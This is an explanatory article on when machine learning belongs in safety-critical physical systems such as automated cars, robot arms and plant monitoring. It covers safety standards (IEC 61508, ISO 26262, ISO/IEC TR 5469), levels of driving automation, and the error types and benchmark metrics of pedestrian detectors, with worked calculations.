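# When machine learning is appropriate in physical systems that can injure people

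## What a learned component is and how engineers judge safety

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include cars, airliners, surgical robots, chemical plants and power grids. For most of their history, engineers controlled these systems with mechanical devices and hand-written software, and over several decades they developed strict methods for showing that the result was safe enough. More recently, they have begun to add parts built with machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. The older methods only partly help engineers decide whether such a part belongs in a given machine, in what role and under what limits, because those methods start from a written statement of what each part must do, and a learned part has no such statement.

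The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study meant to set a research agenda, covers only physical harm. Its typical cases are automated vehicles, robots in health care and the power grid. It leaves out chatbots, as well as bias, privacy and economic harm, while granting that these matter. It describes knowledge as of the end of 2024, so its account of the engineering is still useful in late 2026, but its remarks on which products are on sale need checking. Its top-ranked finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and little contact with each other.

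### A written rule and a fitted model

Suppose a pump feeds a pressure vessel, and an engineer requires the pump's power to be cut if the pressure stays above 12 bar for half a second. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, describes the usual hardware. A sensor detects the unsafe condition, programmable electronics receive the signal, and relays put the machine into a safe state, for instance by cutting power to a motor. A diagnostic device can trigger a second, separate switch-off. The rule has one input and one threshold, so a tester can check its response to 11.9 and 12.1 bar, and a reviewer can read the code in a few minutes.

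Now take a model that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. People collect a large number of street images, and annotators draw a box around every person in each one. The model itself is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which turns an image into a set of predicted boxes. Training consists of choosing the parameters, written together as θ, so as to make the average error on the collected images small:

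$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th image, $y_i$ the annotators' boxes for it, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's prediction, and ℓ a penalty for missing a person, mislabelling an object or putting a box in the wrong place. The sum L is the loss function. The training program runs the model on some images, computes the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. The result is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Training rarely brings the loss to zero. The National Academies point out that even when it does, nothing guarantees zero loss on new images. Mathematicians have proved bounds on the error on new images, but the proofs rely on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

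According to the National Academies, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples," so the pedestrian model's training images define what it has to do. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) also notes, from a safety engineering perspective, that developers using machine learning no longer define the objective directly. If an annotator forgets to draw the box around a child half hidden by a parked car, the specification itself is wrong, because it labels that spot as empty road. And because the loss is an average, rare cases have little effect on it. If wheelchair users appear in one training image in 10,000, missing every one of them adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the share of images the model gets wrong.

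The specification is also bound to be incomplete. The number of possible one-megapixel grey images with 256 brightness levels has about 2.4 million digits, and a car combines its cameras with other sensors. Any training set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples will get an answer between theirs. An engineer can check what the pressure rule does between 11.9 and 12.1 bar, but "between" is hard even to define for images.

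### Why engineers want learning at all

Nobody has produced a set of handwritten rules that works for recognizing pedestrians. A rule that looks for an upright shape of a certain height, with two legs, moving at walking pace, fails on someone crouching to tie a shoe, a person in a long coat, a wheelchair user and anyone whose lower half is behind a car. Changing the rule to cover these cases creates new exceptions. Researchers used to design by hand the visual features that their programs looked for. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, from 26 percent to under 3 percent, according to the National Academies. That is still far above the one failure in a billion that engineers commonly demand of critical systems.

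Machine learning is both appealing and hard to check when no one can define the task exactly. If someone could specify what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian, a conventional program could use that definition, and a tester could check any program against it. Without such a definition, engineers have to use examples both to train the component and to judge it.

Many automated systems don't have to interpret unpredictable surroundings. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway, which runs automatically and has a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, which removes most of what a train would otherwise have to recognise. A car in a city street or a robot sharing a factory floor with workers has no such protection. The National Academies call these settings open worlds, meaning places where new objects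 and behaviour will appear however carefully the designers prepared. They give operation in open worlds as one of the key reasons to consider machine learning in safety-critical systems.

### Hazard, risk and failure rate

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a vessel under too much pressure or a car moving towards a person. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is, which lets engineers compare the risk of a reactor meltdown with that of a car crash. The National Academies define a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. That level can change, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than airline passengers do now.

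A safety function is a function whose failure can lead to injury, death or serious damage. Examples are the pump trip and, in a car whose braking depends on it, pedestrian detection. In its guidance on functional safety, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2005) separates what a safety function must do from the probability that it works when needed. For the pump, the first part is "cut the power above 12 bar" and the second might be "fail at most once in every 1,000 times the trip is needed".

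That second number is a failure rate, and its unit depends on how the function works. A protective device that sits idle most of the time has a failure rate per demand. If the pressure in a vessel climbs too high once every two years and the device fails once in 1,000 demands, the vessel goes unprotected about once in 2,000 years. Equipment that works continuously, such as flight controls, has a failure rate per hour. Road safety uses miles. In a car that averages 30 miles an hour, one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours is one per 3 million miles. Airlines count flights. The National Academies quote a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly daily for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. A vision model's error rate is measured per image. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, many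 of them nearly identical, so a per-image error rate doesn't convert directly into a failure rate per hour.

Redundancy means providing more than one way to perform a function, so that a single failure does not cause harm. Two shut-off devices that each fail once in 1,000 demands will both fail once in a million demands if their failures are independent, but often they are not. For example, low sun can blind two cameras at once, which is one argument for adding radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) instead of a third camera.

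Fallback is what the system does when it can no longer operate safely. The pump can simply switch off, since a pump without power is harmless in most plants. A car at speed has no equally good way to shut down, because stopping dead in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

### The usual safety process

The National Academies describe the established process in eight steps. Engineers working on a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians would begin with hazard analysis, listing the ways the system could hurt someone and tracing the causes. The list would include hitting a pedestrian the system missed and braking hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind. In the risk assessment, they would estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is. They would then develop mitigations, perhaps a second sensor or a lower speed limit, and write safety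 requirements, each with a way to test it. They would design and build the system only after completing these steps.

Next, engineers check that they built the system to its specification (verification) and that the specification suited the purpose (validation). In service, someone has to maintain the system and monitor it for anomalies and wear. The remaining tasks are certification and documentation, and in some sectors a regulator requires both. Many developers collect the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

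McDermid and colleagues argue that this process still applies to machine learning but needs additions. At the requirements step, the designers of a learned component also have to specify data. For each scenario, such as a right turn across a crossing at dusk, they state how many examples the component needs and how those examples must vary. They can train on increasing amounts of data, plot the accuracy, and use the curve to estimate how much more data they need to reach a given target. Setting the target involves a trade-off, since a cheaper, less accurate component leaves more errors for the rest of the design to handle.

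Verification also changes, because mathematical proof methods do not scale to large neural networks. Engineers rely on testing instead, and the National Academies want a separate team to collect its own test data. Monitoring changes the most. For the pump, it mainly means looking for worn parts. A pedestrian model does not wear out, but the street around it changes. When a new kind of vehicle appears, someone has to notice, gather examples and retrain the model.

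### Operating domain and levels of automation

Engineers usually limit their claims about an automated system to an operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and traffic in which they designed it to work. Standards for road vehicles call this the "operational design domain". Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a mapped area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. Defining the domain is easier than demonstrating safety. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a driver.

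The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (SAE International and ISO, 2021). It sorts driving features by how they divide the work between the person and the system.

| Level | SAE name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
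| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System, within its operating domain | System | A person who must take over on request |
| 4 | High automation | System, within its operating domain | System | System |
| 5 | Full automation | System, everywhere | System | System |

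Two boundaries matter most for safety. Between Levels 2 and 3, the duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", even though the car is steering and braking. Between Levels 3 and 4, the duty to handle failures also passes to the system. A Level 3 system that runs into trouble prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a stable stop without help, for instance by switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and calling for assistance. Driverless operation, with no human driver on board or on call to take over at once, is possible only from Level 4 up.

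A driving-automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can move between levels during a trip. The level also reflects the role the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver is doing, so someone asleep at the wheel of a car using a Level 2 feature is still its driver. SAE and ISO exclude automatic emergency braking from the levels because it intervenes only for a moment, but its safety function may still depend on a learned component. A higher level does not mean a higher risk. McDermid and colleagues suspect that shared control around Levels 2 and 3 may be more dangerous than Level 4 or 5, because people supervise automation badly. They prefer analysing the risk of each system to relying on its level.

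### Where learned components work today

Learned components have advanced furthest in road vehicles, where the National Academies already call them indispensable. Factories also use learning widely for robot sensing and planning, but at the time of the study they had put few general-purpose robots into production.

| Setting | What the learned component does | What an error can do to a person |
|---|---|---|
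| Driverless cars | Detects road users, predicts their movement, may help plan the path | The car hits someone it missed or misjudged |
| Driver assistance | Keeps the lane, warns of collisions, assists lane changes | The car leaves its lane or fails to warn an inattentive driver |
| Aircraft functions, largely under study | Interprets sensor data for avionics and drones | A collision with the ground or with other aircraft |
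| Robot arms | Locates objects and people, coordinates movement | The arm grips or strikes a worker it took for an object |
| Plant monitoring | Predicts equipment faults from sensor data | Staff miss a fault that ends in a fire, a leak or a power cut |

In a car or a robot arm, a wrong output from a learned component can cause motion within a fraction of a second. In plant monitoring, a missed fault usually hurts someone only if an operator and a conventional trip, like the one on the pump, also fail to catch it.

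Private buyers can get only modest automation. The National Academies reported that Mercedes offered a Level 3 feature in California and Nevada, but as of July 2026, NHTSA's public guidance was that even the highest level of automation available to consumers requires their undivided attention.

A perception system can contribute to a death even when no part is broken. In the best-known case, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Investigators found that the perception system had kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

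## Which tasks suit a learned model

One requirement for the Uber car in Tempe was to brake for anyone crossing the road. Meeting it takes two very different abilities. A programmer can use basic physics to calculate when to brake from an obstacle's distance and the car's speed, but nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a woman with a bicycle in the dark. An automated car performs many tasks of both kinds, so engineers have to choose between a written rule and a learned component for each task. The published criteria for that choice differ in the factors they use, chiefly how far the effects of a wrong output can spread, whether existing methods can check the component, how uncertain its surroundings are and how serious the consequences of an error would be.

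### The model's role, and whether anyone can check it

For years, the functional safety standards mostly discouraged the use of AI, and engineers had little other guidance. The general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how rarely they may fail. A pump trip that may fail once in 1,000 demands is at the strict end of SIL 2. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. That reading is a little too broad, since the entry in question is headed "artificial intelligence fault correction" and has nothing to do with perception. The related railway, process and machinery standards are as strict, and the nuclear and aviation standards ban AI from the most critical functions.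 ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, permitted AI only by not mentioning it.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report that informs engineers without imposing requirements, sets out a more useful scheme. It sorts each use of AI along two scales. One of these, the usage level, describes how the AI can affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
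|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | A detector that triggers a driverless car's brakes |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | Diagnostics that check a brake sensor |
| B1 | Helps only during development, on a function that can then decide automatically | A program that fits an airbag's firing threshold to crash data |
| B2 | Helps only during development, with no automated decision | A tool that suggests test cases to engineers |
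| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A wear predictor that changes how often a trip has to act |
| D | Stays outside the safety function, behind a barrier that prevents any effect on it | A fuel-saving program with no access to the shutdown system |

The technology class describes how far existing safety methods apply. A component belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover part of that work and engineers can find additional methods for the rest. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

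Under TR 5469, a Class I component may be used at any usage level, and a Class II component must meet extra requirements at every level from A1 to C. A Class III component may be used only at level D, where the barrier protects the safety function from whatever the model does. Level D is also the only level where a model may keep learning in service, because each update after testing can change the behaviour that testers examined.

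A component learned from data doesn't necessarily fall in the harder classes. If training produces a simple linear function, engineers can read its parameters, compare them with what they know about the machine and verify them, after which the ordinary standards apply. A deep neural network has too many parameters to check this way. The software libraries that carry out its arithmetic can still count as Class I, but the trained model more likely falls in Class II or III.

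The classification of a pedestrian detector as Class II or Class III is crucial, but TR 5469 leaves it to judgement. It does suggest four checks on the data, based on the hazard analysis, as possible additional methods. The first two are whether the data include every dangerous situation the analysis identified, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, and whether they cover variations of each situation in clothing, light and weather. The others are whether the examples are numerous and diverse enough, and whether the model's answers stay the same under changes a person would consider irrelevant. Even if all four checks pass, the developer may not know how much risk remains. Fixes also interfere with each other. Adding images of children to repair one weakness may change how the model handles cyclists, so testers cannot check each repair separately, as they would with conventional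 software.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a design for buildings that contain hydrogen equipment. A learned model predicts how leaking gas will spread, and operators see its predictions. A separate emergency shutdown, built on conventional logic, handles the safety function. The paper therefore places the model at level D, where even a hard-to-check neural network is acceptable. This classification is right with respect to the shutdown, but an operator who sees a prediction of clean air may walk into a room that is filling with hydrogen. The usage levels don't capture that risk because they measure only the effect on the safety function. Level C would arguably be the more cautious choice.

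ISO and the IEC are now turning the advice into requirements in a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to the proposal, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI, and this makes adoption difficult for industry. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 as a project begun in February 2025 and intended for use alongside the existing standards. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 in April 2026. For now, developers can classify a component under TR 5469, but they then have no agreed list of requirements to meet.

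### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), the engineer Mary Cummings extends Jens Rasmussen's classification of tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Skill-based tasks, like keeping a car in its lane, become almost automatic with practice. Rule-based tasks follow a known procedure, such as stopping at a red light. Knowledge-based tasks arise when no procedure fits and a person has to reason from an understanding of the situation, as a driver does when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Expertise-based tasks require judgement built on long experience, in the most uncertain situations.

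Uncertainty rises along this sequence, and Cummings argues that the case for automation weakens as it does. A machine can take over a skill-based task if its sensors are dependable, as an autopilot does when it holds altitude. It can take over a rule-based task if it can tell which rule applies. In tasks beyond these, people fill gaps in what they see with what they know about the world, which Cummings calls top-down reasoning. Machine learning works bottom-up from patterns in data and has little else to use when the pattern is new. Her claim about what learned models can't do dates from 2021 and may become partly outdated, but her advice to assess a task's uncertainty before automating it doesn't depend on the generation of models.

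The four categories describe how tasks feel to people, though, and that can mislead. Seeing a pedestrian takes a person no effort, so it looks like a skill, yet engineers find it the hardest part of driving to make reliable. Cummings deals with this by treating perception as a condition for everything above it, because a car that misreads a stop sign will apply the wrong rule even if it follows that rule correctly. So an engineer using her scheme learns more from the quality of the sensing than from the task's category.

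### Uncertainty and the cost of error

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Kush Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh, 2017) defines safety as keeping both risk and epistemic uncertainty low for outcomes severe enough to count as harm. Risk is the average loss from errors when one knows how often each outcome occurs, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing. Training a model to minimise its average loss addresses only risk, and only if the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases in service, there are enough examples in every region that matters, and the loss reflects the real harm. These limits matter little for film recommendations, where a bad suggestion hurts nobody, but Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that minimising average loss is often not enough for a car or a surgical robot.

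A small calculation shows why both quantities matter. Suppose a model reports a probability p that a shape ahead is a person. Let $C_m$ be the cost of hitting someone and $C_f$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If hitting a person is 1,000 times worse than braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability that the shape ahead is a person exceeds about 0.1 percent. This rule is sensible if the model's probabilities are accurate. But if the shape is a person in a costume unlike anything in the training images, the model may output an unjustified 0.01 percent, and a car following the rule would drive on. Lowering the threshold further doesn't solve this, because a car that brakes at very low probabilities will soon be hit from behind. The National Academies recommend hedging instead. If the vision system can't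 identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down as it approaches, which gives the system more time and a better view.

Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss, as one remedy, letting a model decline to answer and pass the case to a person. A radiologist can review a difficult scan later in the day, but a car travelling at 50 km/h can't wait for a person to review its situation. A task suits a learned model better when there is time for a person to check doubtful answers, and neither TR 5469's usage levels nor Cummings's categories measure that directly.

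### Where the car standard presumes written rules

Under ISO 26262, engineers analyse each hazard and either assign it an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest, or classify it as needing only ordinary quality management. The safety goal for that hazard inherits the level, as do the requirements that engineers derive from the goal. Part 6 of the standard lists software development methods and grades each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines what happens to this process when the software uses machine learning.

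An engineer working under the standard breaks each requirement into smaller ones until every piece of code can be traced to a requirement, but no parameter in a neural network can be traced to "detect children". The closest equivalent to a requirement is the training set, which Salay and colleagues consider inherently incomplete. The recommended testing methods are also much less useful for neural networks. One of them, branch coverage, means running enough tests to exercise every branch of the code. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all the code while revealing almost nothing about the model.

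Salay and colleagues found further conflicts between ISO 26262 and how developers use machine learning. The standard assumes a design made of separate parts with defined functions, but a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such parts. The standard also deals with harm from malfunctions, but learning can introduce other hazards. A driver may stop paying attention because a learned feature works well most of the time, and that can cause a crash without a malfunction.

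The car industry has since supplemented ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers harm from functions that are inadequate but not broken, as with the perception system in Tempe. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components and works together with the other two. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates the charge left in a car battery. In its process, engineers first decide which parts of the system can stay under ISO 26262 unchanged. They then assign AI-specific safety requirements to the remaining parts and revise the design of the whole system as they learn what the model can and can't do. This process accommodates learned components but doesn't supply the missing definition of a pedestrian.

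### The specification argument

The conflicts with the older standards add up to a general case against using learning in safety functions:

1. A component may carry a safety function only if engineers have a complete specification of what it must do.
2. A learned component has no complete specification.
3. Therefore a learned component may not carry a safety function.

The demand for a complete specification is reasonable because, as TR 5469 points out, a vague one makes verification difficult and even the definition of the safety function uncertain. But completeness depends on the level of description. "Stop before hitting any person in the vehicle's path, and fail less than once in so many hours" is a usable requirement for a car, although it doesn't refer to pixels. Testers can check the car against it because people agree almost perfectly on whether a clear photograph contains a pedestrian,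 even if they can't write down the rule they use to decide.

Without a written rule, testers can draw conclusions about cases they didn't test only by assuming that the next pedestrian will resemble those the detector has already found. A complete specification is therefore valuable mainly because it justifies generalising beyond the tests, and anyone without one needs some other reason to believe that the tests represent conditions on the street. TR 5469 allows for such a substitute, since developers may pursue completeness through an extremely detailed specification, data that cover the environment, or a combination of the two.

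People often reply to this argument that human drivers have no complete specification either. No licensing authority has defined what a learner driver must recognise as a pedestrian, and a driving test covers well under an hour of ordinary traffic. They are right that a dangerous machine can be controlled without a complete specification, since society already lets hundreds of millions of people drive. But the comparison gives less support to any particular model. A short test is enough for people because candidates have much the same eyes, brains and years of experience of the world as earlier drivers, and decades of crash statistics show roughly how such people drive. A new model shares none of this, so an hour of good driving is much weaker evidence of how it will drive. A blind spot in the model also affects every car that runs the same version, rather than just one. Anyone who relies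 on the comparison with human drivers therefore has to show that the model's record is equally good, and how much driving that requires is a statistical question.

Large perception models, which TR 5469 describes as having no individual statements to trace, have no complete specification. A simple fitted function whose parameters an engineer can read does have one, because the parameters become the specification once the engineer approves them. Between these cases, engineers can often specify part of the behaviour. They cannot define a pedestrian, but they can require that an object's label stay stable from one image to the next while the object is in plain view, a requirement the software in Tempe would have failed.

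So the argument is only against trusting a large network with a safety function on the basis of conventional verification alone. It leaves open whether measured failure rates, a runtime monitor that can override the model, or a narrower operating domain could provide the missing assurance.

### Three tasks

An airbag controller, a pedestrian detector and a predictor of bearing wear come out very differently under these criteria.

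| Criterion | Firing an airbag | Detecting pedestrians | Predicting bearing wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers write the rule? | Yes, from mechanics | No | For known faults, but less well for remaining life |
| TR 5469 usage level | A1 in the car, B1 if learning only sets the threshold | A1 in a driverless car | C, or D with full separation |
| Cummings's category | Rule-based, dependable sensor | Skill-based, undependable sensing | Rule-based for known faults, expertise-based for forecasts |
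| Cost of an error | Severe, within milliseconds | Severe, within seconds | Usually moderate, over days or weeks |
| Would a conventional method do? | Yes | Only at low speed or behind barriers | Often |

The criteria agree about the airbag. A controller has a few hundredths of a second to decide whether to fire, and both errors can injure someone, since an airbag that goes off on an open road can cause the crash. In its simplest form, the controller adds up the deceleration a over a short window w to find how much speed the car has lost:

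$$\Delta v = \int_{t-w}^{t} a(s)\,ds$$

A simple airbag controller fires the airbag if Δv, the change in the car's speed, passes a threshold. A deceleration of 20 g (20 times the acceleration of gravity) lasting 20 milliseconds reduces the car's speed by about 14 km/h. A pothole jolt of the same strength lasting 2 milliseconds reduces it by only 1.4 km/h. Real controllers combine several sensors and use more elaborate rules, but engineers can still explain what each quantity means. A neural network might classify borderline crashes better, but it would have to learn from the few cars a manufacturer can afford to wreck, and nobody could intervene if it made a mistake. Learning makes more sense during development, when a program can fit the threshold to crash records and engineers can check the resulting value in km/h.

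Pedestrian detection suits a learned model because no one can write an explicit rule for recognising a pedestrian, but the lack of a rule also makes the model hard to verify. Slow vehicles can use a conventional alternative. Factory vehicles, for example, can carry a laser scanner that stops them for any solid object. With braking at 3 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 6 km/h stops in about half a metre, so it can wait until something is directly in its way. At 50 km/h, it needs about 32 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. At that range, the car has to distinguish a post on the kerb from a person about to step out, because a rule that stopped it for every solid object near the road would keep it from moving at all. Engineers who want city speeds therefore have to accept a learned detector, which the older standards can't fully assess.

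A detector's role makes a large difference, even if its parameters stay the same. In a car with automatic emergency braking and an attentive driver, a missed detection leaves the driver in much the same position as without the feature. TR 5469 places AI at level C if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. Such a detector could qualify, provided it seldom triggers unnecessary braking and the driver doesn't come to depend on it. In driverless operation, the same detector is at level A1, and there may be no backup if it misses something.

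Bearing wear is the most favourable of these tasks for learning, though a good deal of it doesn't need any. When a ball rolls over a crack in the outer ring of a bearing, the machine vibrates at a frequency that follows from geometry:

$$f = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

Here n is the number of balls, $f_r$ the shaft's rotations per second, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle on which the balls run, and φ the angle at which they touch the ring. With eight balls, 30 rotations a second, a diameter ratio of 0.2 and an angle of zero, the crack produces a signal at 96 hertz. A technician can set an alarm at that frequency without a learned model. A learned model becomes useful when speed and load keep changing, or when operators want to know how many weeks the bearing has left. Cummings's categories suggest caution about such forecasts, which experienced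 mechanics make by judgement. TR 5469 is more permissive, because a separate vibration trip can stop the machine if the forecast is wrong. The two are compatible if the model advises and a mechanic decides, and there is usually time for the mechanic to do so.

Such a predictor still needs some care even with the trip in place, so it normally belongs at level C. Suppose a bearing seizes without warning once in ten years and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands. The machine then keeps running after such a seizure about once in 10,000 years. If managers trust the predictor enough to cancel routine inspections, and seizures without warning rise to one a year, this happens about once in 1,000 years with the same trip.

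## Computer vision and the errors it makes

When a car relies on a learned detector to find pedestrians, the danger depends on which errors the detector makes, how long they last and what the rest of the car does during them.

### From pixels to a braking decision

A colour camera with two million pixels produces about six million numbers per frame. An object detector, usually a deep neural network, passes them through many layers. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes.

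*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes the most common design for an object detector. The network scores many overlapping candidate regions, called anchors, for how likely each is to contain an object. Most networks also output a class, such as pedestrian or cyclist, and a correction to the region's position and size. One pedestrian usually produces high scores in several anchors, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Because two people can overlap in an image, this step sometimes deletes the box around a child standing in front of an adult. Some newer detectors output a list of objects directly, without this step.

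Software then discards every box whose score, usually called its confidence, is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it discards the box around a pedestrian scored at 0.48. Engineers can lower the threshold to keep that box, but the software will then also keep more boxes around shadows and signposts. The scores are also unreliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) notes that changes in weather or light can lead to wrong predictions with high confidence and correct ones with low confidence.

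Next, a tracker links the boxes over time. It predicts where each known object should be, matches the new boxes to these predictions, and corrects its estimates of position and speed. It also estimates the probability that each object exists, and lowers it whenever no box matches. The planner uses the tracks to forecast where each object is going and decides whether to brake. A robot arm working near people can use the same sequence to decide whether to stop.

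A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, but how well depends on how it models missed detections. Motro and Ghosh give an example from KITTI, a collection of street recordings from Karlsruhe. For three frames, the detector missed a car that was still there, probably because the car was distant and its black paint absorbed the laser light. Before the misses, the tracker had put the probability that the car existed at 99.9 percent. If the tracker treats each miss as an independent event with a 5 percent chance, that probability drops to 11 percent. If it treats an undetected object as likely to stay undetected for a while, the probability drops only to 87.5 percent.

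### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No box around a pedestrian | The car doesn't brake, or the robot arm moves into a worker |
| False detection | A box around a shadow | The car brakes hard and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Misclassification | A cyclist labelled as a pedestrian | The planner expects walking pace and pulls out too late |
| Wrong distance | A correct box, placed 5 metres too far away | Braking starts too late |

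Camera-based systems are prone to distance errors because they have to infer depth from a flat image. When Motro and Ghosh wrote, the best camera-based detectors could locate a vehicle only to within several metres. At 50 km/h, a 5-metre error can delay braking by more than a third of a second. Misclassification can also delay braking if the system keeps changing an object's label, as it did before the 2018 crash in Tempe.

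False detections limit how far engineers can reduce missed ones. Suppose a camera delivers ten frames a second, and once in a million frames the detector starts reporting a nonexistent pedestrian and continues long enough to trigger the brakes. The car will then brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. On a motorway, each of those stops could injure people in the car or in the one behind it.

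### What a benchmark score leaves out

Researchers usually compare detectors on a benchmark, a fixed set of images with annotated boxes. A predicted box B counts as correct if it overlaps the annotated box A by enough, measured as intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that were correct. Average precision combines the two over all confidence thresholds. Most papers report the mean of average precision over all classes (mAP).

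*EPSM* (2025) points out that these measures don't account for what kind of object the detector missed or how fast it was moving. A parked car 80 metres away counts as much as one pulling out in front. Overlap also doesn't capture the direction of an error. If the predicted box for a 10-metre lorry is 1.5 metres too short, the IoU is 0.85 whichever end is missing. The error hardly matters at the far end, but at the near end it means the car will overestimate the gap to the lorry by 1.5 metres. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a metric that penalises boxes that fail to cover the near side, and checks it against collision rates in simulation.

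A detector's safety-weighted score can be lower or higher than its standard score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) tested several older detectors. On the KITTI dataset, one of them, Faster R-CNN, scored much lower on safety than on mean average precision (mAP), the standard metric. In a rural scene with only two objects, the safety scores were much higher than the standard ones because the object the detectors kept missing was too far away to matter.

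There is also evidence that standard benchmark scores predict driving performance well. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connected detectors to a planner in a driving simulator and compared their benchmark scores with how well the simulated car drove. The standard scores were clearly better predictors than a metric built around the planner's own behaviour, whose correlation with the number of collisions was 0.77. The study used only one planner and, as the paper notes, another might depend on different features of the detections. But I see no reason to doubt that better detectors tend to lead to better driving. Benchmark scores can therefore help an engineer choose between two detectors, but they don't measure how often a car using the better one will hit a person.

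The same failure rate can also matter more in one place than another, which an average over all images can't show. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gave a simulated vehicle the same probability of perception failure in different situations. At high speed, failures reduced safety more on the open road than at intersections, but at low speed they reduced it more at intersections.

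### From frames to encounters

A benchmark counts frames, but a pedestrian meets the car over a whole series of them. Suppose, as an illustration, that a detector misses a pedestrian in 3 percent of frames, and that the car hits someone only if it misses them ten times in a row, which takes one second at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

$$0.03^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-16}$$

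Even if the approach lasts 50 frames and the run can start at any of 41 points, the total probability stays below 3 in 10^14, so by this calculation the detector is practically perfect.

Now suppose that the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual costume. Let s be the share of such people, q the miss rate per frame for everyone else, and k the number of misses in a row that leads to a crash. The risk per encounter is then

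$$P = s + (1-s)\,q^k$$

If s is 0.001, the risk is 1 in 1,000, over a trillion times higher than before. The benchmark score would barely change, because the detector's overall miss rate is still 3 percent if it misses everyone else in 2.9 percent of frames.

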